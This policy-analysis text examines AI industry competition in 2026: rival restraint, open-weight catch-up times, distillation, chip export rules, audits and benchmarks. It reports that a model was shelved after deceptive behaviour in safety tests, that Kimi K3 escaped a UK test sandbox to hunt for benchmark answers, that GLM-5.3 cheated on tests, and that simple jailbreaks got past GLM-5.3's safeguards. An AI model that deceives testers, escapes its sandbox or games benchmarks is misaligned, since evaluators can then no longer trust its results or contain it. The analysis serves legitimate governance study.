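Even so, the episode is only modest evidence of restraint. Altman matched a promise of access, which is a much smaller concession than a delay. Pachocki's statement shows that senior people at OpenAI favoured slowing down before the essay appeared, so Altman may have been moving that way already. Musk endorsed the essay too, though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Critics thought the exercise served Anthropic's market position.

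On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. It is hard to know what would count as keeping this promise, and rivals would need a baseline before they could hold OpenAI to it. Three major releases in a year would be a slowdown only if the company had planned more, and outsiders do not see the plan. They can measure how quickly the published models improve, but a company may have stronger ones that it uses only internally.

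In a more concrete case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It had expected to launch the model, which was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. These included deceptive behaviour, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

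A rival's cross-test almost certainly played no part, because the model was unreleased and neither the 2025 exercise nor the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 covered unreleased models. OpenAI had other outside reasons to be careful. It faced public anger and a class-action lawsuit over the July escapes, and its chief executive was due at the White House the next day. Competition may have mattered indirectly, since a second scandal could have sent customers to Anthropic or Google. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much weight its managers gave that risk.

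Under a coordinated pause, the news that a leading model had behaved deceptively in tests would have served as notice to OpenAI's competitors, and Anthropic and Google would have stopped related work until they understood the problem. Neither announced a pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about six weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of that. OpenAI had given up one model, but its customers waited only from October to mid-November for a newer one.

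The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June. No competitor can order such a suspension, and none appears to have persuaded another leading developer to withdraw a model.

Rivals could restrain one another in ways outsiders can't see. Executives may warn each other privately, and a company may decide against a reckless release because it expects the others to retaliate. The companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about this influence, since consumers are already suing several of them over an alleged agreement to slow down. A company would naturally attribute a delay to its own tests instead. The most convincing evidence of mutual restraint would be a developer holding back a model because a competitor's model had failed its tests, even though the developer's own model had passed. No leading developer announced such a delay in 2026.

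## How quickly other developers catch up

Each year it costs less to match a given AI model and more to build the best one. Cheaper training may therefore only let other developers compete with the leading developers' older models. People sometimes confuse these trends and conclude that anyone will soon be able to compete with the leaders.

### Two costs moving in opposite directions

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain both trends with one model. A developer spends an amount i on computing power for training. The price of chips determines how many operations that money buys, and the algorithms determine how good a model those operations produce. Performance is therefore

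p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time. For about a decade and a half, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled roughly every two years. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a fixed result about 3.6-fold a year. Actual costs fell about as fast. Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

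As the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls, more developers can afford that level (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to reach each new capability first, while others are still working towards the previous one.

If efficiency triples every year, a result that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million after two years and $3.7 million after three. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. If chips also get cheaper at the rate Pilz and colleagues give, the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year.

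| Yearly fall in cost | $100 million result after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (slow end of the interval) | $15 million | $6 million |
| 4-fold (central estimate) | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 7.5-fold (fast end) | $1.8 million | $240,000 |

The true uncertainty is larger because the data end in 2023, before reasoning models became common. The table also covers only the training run, not the experiments and staff that make it possible. Some inventions, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small developer may therefore gain less than the average suggests.

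Meanwhile the leaders keep spending more. Training costs at the frontier rise about 3.5-fold a year, and the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on a model today, and only one increases its budget 3.5-fold a year. In two years, at the central estimate, the developer with the flat budget can build a model that would cost $1.6 billion today. The other will be spending $1.2 billion and can build one that would cost nearly $20 billion today. The first developer will be well past today's frontier but far behind its competitor.

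Followers can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task improves results very little. But Pilz and colleagues also point to contests such as financial trading, where being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal. Their basic model assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency. In practice, leading developers keep many of their discoveries secret, which slows followers down, while open-weight releases let followers avoid the cost of training.

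### Measured catch-up times

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

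*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day that a closed model on general release had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

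These methods can give very different gaps for the same events. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain score on 1 January, a better closed model comes out on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches that first score on 15 March. Raschka's method gives a gap of 73 days. Epoch AI's gives about two weeks, because the older closed model was the best available until the end of February.

The gap also depends on when someone measures it. It is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. If a new open-weight model came out every 120 days and each was 64 days behind on release, the average gap would be 124 days.

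### Why the benchmark matters

In April 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public.

On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But both models got almost everything right, so those contests could hardly have shown a gap. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

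Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight models also do worse on private tests because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. When Epoch AI tried models on its own office work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Respectable public indexes can also disagree. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), while GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index.

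Hacking is the best-studied single skill. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on short exercises and long simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on the short exercises and almost seven months behind on the long attacks. Most open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

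Progress can be uneven even within hacking. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on a different set of tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model roughly matched one Anthropic had released in June and that the overall gap had "broadly held".

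A striking ability can also spread faster than general skill. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models could build complete, sophisticated software exploits unaided. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by September. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI tested the model separately and also rated it highly.

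Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a seven-month gap in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
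| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | Best available | 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

A reasonable overall figure for 2026 is three to eight months, with the longer gaps mostly on private, practical or specialised tests.

The gap between developers' best systems is probably larger than these measures show, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. If a leading developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower does the same for one month, the real gap is two months longer than the gap between their release dates. The comparisons also leave out models that are never released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, for example, but its developers could still learn from it.

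### Smaller machines and lower prices

A downloadable model may still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, or nearly 50 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A university or a medium-sized company could rent enough hardware, but a hobbyist would need a much smaller model.

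Those smaller models improve quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding is now more than a year old, and it used benchmark scores, which probably overstate small models' abilities. Small models store less knowledge and may do worse on unfamiliar work.

People can pay someone else to run a model for them. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. On the tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. But developers also sell small closed models cheaply. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and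 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

Open-weight models have gained many users because of their low prices. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking overstates their popularity, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't use OpenRouter.

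### How much distillation explains

Ordinary progress in algorithms only partly explains how followers stay so close. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much compute to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, progress in algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. That leaves about a sevenfold difference, some of which may come from better engineering at Moonshot or from tuning to benchmarks.

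Distillation could explain some of the rest, because it lets a follower learn from worked solutions that the leader's model may have found only after a lot of trial and error.

Epoch AI compares distillation with two other ways of catching up: inventing better methods and copying the leaders' methods. It doubts that either favours small developers much. The leaders can pay more for researchers and run more experiments, and they can copy a follower's published work just as easily. Distillation helps the follower more because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from.

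Distillation doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens can be enough to teach another model much of what DeepSeek-R1 can do, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a small model can't learn everything R1 can do. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs to catch up several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

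A saving of that size would fit the measured gaps. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, and the cost of a fixed result falls fourfold a year. The follower would reach the leader's present level in about ten and a half months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, it would get there in about five and a half months.

Distillation has other limits. A model usually needs its own practice to reason well on long tasks, so a follower still has to build training environments and pay for that stage. The follower also can't copy a model that the leader keeps private. A headline in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the Chrome test. That would make sense if the models it learned from had refused to demonstrate attacks.

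On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

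Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but thinks distillation shortens the expensive final step from a strong model to one near the frontier. The Kimi K2.5 figures are consistent with any of these accounts, since they show only that something beyond ordinary progress was at work.

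OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about distillation. This is useful because a customer who loses access at one company can open new accounts at another. The warnings probably can't stop distillation altogether, because developers need to sell answers to make money and a distiller's questions can look like ordinary work.

### Chips and export rules

Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but the follower still has to train and serve its model. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of energy for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

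Chinese developers have got around some US restrictions on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. If each new model were still only 64 days behind at release, Moonshot's average gap would grow from about five months to eight just because its models came out less often. Another open-weight developer might release a model in between, but most of the strongest ones are also Chinese.

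Huawei's chips could eventually make up for the loss of Nvidia's. TechNode reported in December that they already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. This is only modest evidence that China can train frontier models without Nvidia, because answering customers' requests is easier to spread across separate machines than training is.

Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai and its chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He has an interest in persuading China's government to support companies like his, but Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. By its index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

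### Whether the leading group is growing

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, up from 157 for the Gemini model released in early September. The same three companies still led, but their scores were closer than they had been for months.

Many more developers are just behind the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Meta and Amazon all offer models that would have been among the world's best at some point in the past year or so, which is good enough for many customers. Mozilla thinks both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

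The most likely new leaders are companies that already have the chips, such as Meta and SpaceXAI. In April 2026, Meta's closed Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, less than three points behind the best model then available. OpenAI released a stronger model two weeks later. One or two companies like Meta and SpaceXAI could join the leaders without making it any more affordable for others to do so.

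Open-weight models seem unlikely to overtake closed models, even if they are now improving faster. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for them and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would take the lead in about 11 months. But copying and distillation get less useful as a follower approaches the model it is learning from, so to overtake, it would need better ideas or more compute.

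Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made a bolder forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

Revenue may matter more than technical skill in the long run, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), since companies need income to pay for the next model. Leading developers can also use their best unreleased models to speed up their research, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow.

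If research speeds up, a constant delay will leave followers further behind in ability. At the 4.4-month lag Mozilla reports, the best closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. If the length of task that closed models can handle started doubling twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can.

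## What wider access does to audits, benchmarks and restraint

A developer that trails the leaders by only a few months can offer much of what they sell without joining any of their arrangements. If its models are open-weight, other people can also change them after release. The leaders' plans for checking one another mostly assume a few companies with closed models.

### Audits of models that other people can change

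More people can examine an open-weight model than a closed one, and in more depth, but a copy that causes harm may differ from the one they examined.

Z.ai took several precautions with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. It also withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. But anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring and retrain the model to undo its refusals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3. An audit of the complete system is therefore a poor guide to many of the copies in use.

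Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 without needing Z.ai's agreement. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests. Z.ai can use the result to improve its own service and its next model, but it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

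Even unmodified weights can behave differently depending on who runs them. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's model on two services. Moonshot's own service had reasoning switched on and the company's filter active, while an outside company's service ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. Someone who read only about Moonshot's service might badly misjudge the other one. Because reasoning and filtering changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused any difference in the results.

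Auditors can partly get around these problems by testing a version of the model retrained to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of the original. If the retrained model still can't do something harmful, most modified copies probably can't either. That conclusion holds only until somebody finds a better way to retrain the model, so auditors would need to repeat the test every so often.

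Wider access also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a clinic installs a modified model that gives dangerous advice, the original developer can blame the modification, and the person who made it may be anonymous. An auditor could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. The clinic could then confirm that it had the version the auditor examined. This would help careful users, but it would not stop people who want a version without safeguards from using one. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) examines that problem in connection with terrorism.

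### Benchmarks with more models and more testers

Wider access lets more people run a benchmark and catch misleading scores, but it also gives more models a chance to cheat. Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The model was looking for a benchmark's answers (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Two months later, Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) described similar behaviour in tests by the security company Irregular.

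Cheating can change a ranking without producing a suspiciously high score. A model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and finds the answers to a random quarter of all the tasks, will score about 70%. That may look like ordinary progress unless someone reads the record of what the model did.

Companies also compare models that ran under different conditions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. According to the footnotes, as described in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. It took competitors' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' reports and its own runs. Differences like these could easily account for the 0.7-point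 gap between Kimi and Opus, but probably not for the larger gap with GPT-6 Astra.

Government testers can't always test models under equal conditions either. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On the 41 flaws in the Chrome test mentioned earlier, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best American models gained it on an average of 20. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on those 41 tasks.

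The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore exaggerate the advantage an attacker would gain by choosing an American model. They better indicate what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, or what a trusted defender could do with special access.

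There are also too many combinations of model, effort level and host to test. Twelve developers with two models each, three effort levels and two hosts per model would produce 144 versions. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts with every version would cost around $122,000 at that price. A government institute could afford this, but its staff would have to check 1,440 records for cheating. For its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI chose two open-weight models, each likely to be the strongest at hacking when it came out, so a weaker model with unusual faults could go unexamined.

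### When outsiders share the reward for restraint

In the repeated game described earlier, each leading developer gets C per period when they all hold back, D when it alone races and P when they all race. Holding back pays if the chance of catching a cheat in each period, q, is high enough:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(D − C) / [δ(C − P)]

With C = 3, D = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, q has to be at least 0.11.

If outside developers that never joined the agreement catch up, some of the leaders' customers move to them while the leaders hold back, and C falls from 3 to 2. A leader that cheats then gains 3 per period instead of 2, and loses 1 instead of 2 once the others respond. The required chance of detection triples to 0.33.

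The outsiders might also overtake the whole group. If this has a 20% chance of happening in each period, and the agreement is worthless afterwards, the leaders should give the future less weight, in effect lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The required chance of detection is then 1.17, which is more than certainty, so the leaders would break the agreement even if they were sure to catch one another.

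But wider access can also reduce what a developer gains by cheating and racing ahead, since others may soon copy what it releases. If D falls to 3 as well, and the group is in no danger of losing its lead, the requirement returns to 0.11.

| What wider access changes | C | D | P | δ | Detection chance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Holding back pays less | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
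| Holding back pays less, and the group may lose its lead | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.17 (impossible) |
| Holding back and racing alone both pay less | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Both pay less, and the group may lose its lead | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Holding back and racing together both pay less | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The outcome depends on which payoff changes most. If all three shrank by the same proportion, the requirement wouldn't change. If C fell as low as P, holding back would be no better than an open race, so the threat of returning to racing would deter no one.

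Wider access probably reduces D mainly for models that a developer releases, since competitors can't distil models it uses only internally. It might therefore make a developer less tempted to launch a product early, but not much less tempted to train a stronger model in secret. Secret training is also harder to detect than an early launch, so an agreement that covered only releases would be easier to keep but would leave out much of the danger.

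### What a delay can buy

Even if an agreement can't last, the time it gives society to prepare may be useful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available.

Toner argues that strict, permanent limits on access are not the only way to prevent AI-aided attacks. She accepts that criminals and terrorists will try to misuse powerful models. But the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly, so a government that wanted to keep it scarce would have to watch more and more people. If a model needs a huge computing cluster to help a novice make a pathogen today, officials can watch a few companies, but they would have to watch almost everyone once a gaming computer is enough.

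The buffer can be longer than the catch-up time. If testers foresee an ability four months before a leading developer reaches it, and others catch up three months after that, defenders have seven months to prepare. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays before open release. For cybersecurity, she suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, build the newest AI into defensive software and plan for recovery after an attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection. She offers these as illustrations because she is not a specialist in either field.

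In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build exploits unaided, to trusted defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Projects patched flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reported them. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures, which show that it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and poor AI-written bug reports were already taking up their time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches, according to an article on longform.social. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and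 patching them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right about that, attackers may already have had comparable tools, and the head start was shorter than Anthropic thought.

By Anthropic's account, access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview stayed limited for about five months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

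The patching figures roughly show how much the catch-up time matters. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) announced the programme on 7 April, so maintainers had patched 97 flaws within about 45 days. At that pace they would patch about 12% of the 1,596 disclosed flaws in three months and 49% in twelve. The true pace might be faster, since Anthropic had probably reported some of the flaws only days earlier. But the total excludes flaws Anthropic had not yet disclosed, and a patch protects only those who install it.

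A twelve-month catch-up time can give defenders more than four times as much time for repairs as a three-month one, because they have to verify and report flaws first. If that takes two months, they have ten months left for repairs instead of one. A hospital might install an urgent update within three months, but it would usually need at least a year's budget to replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

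Defences against biological threats take even longer to develop. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took eleven months after the new coronavirus's genome was published to get a vaccine authorised in the United States, even with enormous public support. With three months' warning, protective equipment and DNA screening would be a more sensible focus than a new vaccine.

A leader can also waste its lead by shelving a strong model and telling nobody what the model could do. Outsiders may still develop the same ability, and defenders will have done nothing to prepare. Secrecy prevents distillation, but giving access only to trusted defenders keeps much of that advantage and lets them start preparing.

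Toner doesn't think adaptation will always work. Several threats might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. She is also less optimistic about AI systems that act on their own against human wishes, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that the warnings about GLM-5.3 have so far looked exaggerated. By 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may never learn which model was involved.

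### Safety practice outside the leading group

The leaders' precautions are uneven, but those of most other developers appear weaker. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The highest possible score was 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
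|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so nationality alone doesn't explain the grades. Meta got a D+ and Elon Musk's AI business got an F. These two have the computing power to join the leaders soonest. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the institute found none. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's grade to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own efforts.

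The index depends partly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that is careful in private could get a worse grade than it deserves. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. No company, including the leaders, got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

CAISI (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. However, it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

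Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was at least a step towards the leading developers' practice. One expert told Baptista and Chen that risk management for open-weight models in China was "becoming more sophisticated". But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the limits were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and fix some urgent flaws, but hardly enough for most organisations to install the fixes.

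Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing security-related material at two stages of training while keeping general programming tasks. It then measured the effect by having models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
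| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model's chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That is a real sacrifice for a company trying to match the leaders. But the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, perhaps because a model also learns much of what a hacker needs from general programming practice. An attacker could also have used DeepSeek's model, which scored higher in the same test.

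Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also said closed models at least three months old were still ahead of K3.1 Pro. AISI's December tests broadly support this, since K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June.

Moonshot's aim is a kind of conditional commitment, because each advance by a closed developer lets Moonshot release something more dangerous. If the leaders slowed their progress in hacking, a follower that kept to Moonshot's rule would have to slow down too, without signing any agreement. No leader can rely on this yet, because Moonshot can change its mind and other open-weight developers have made no similar promise.

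### Checks that can reach many developers

If three developers each test the other two, they run six tests in total. Twelve developers would have to run 132, and most of them would have little reason to trust each other. Effective checks on a larger group will probably have to come from governments or from organisations that many developers depend on.

Chip makers and cloud companies are well placed to notice large training runs. A developer that needs 100,000 advanced chips has very few suppliers, and a government could require those suppliers to identify large customers or refuse some of them. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit how many organisations build clusters of that size, but says they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

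Such controls also become less effective at restricting any particular ability over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for that ability every eight months, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now will take 12,500 in two years. Suppliers can't see how people use downloaded models on their own machines, and they lose money when they turn a customer away.

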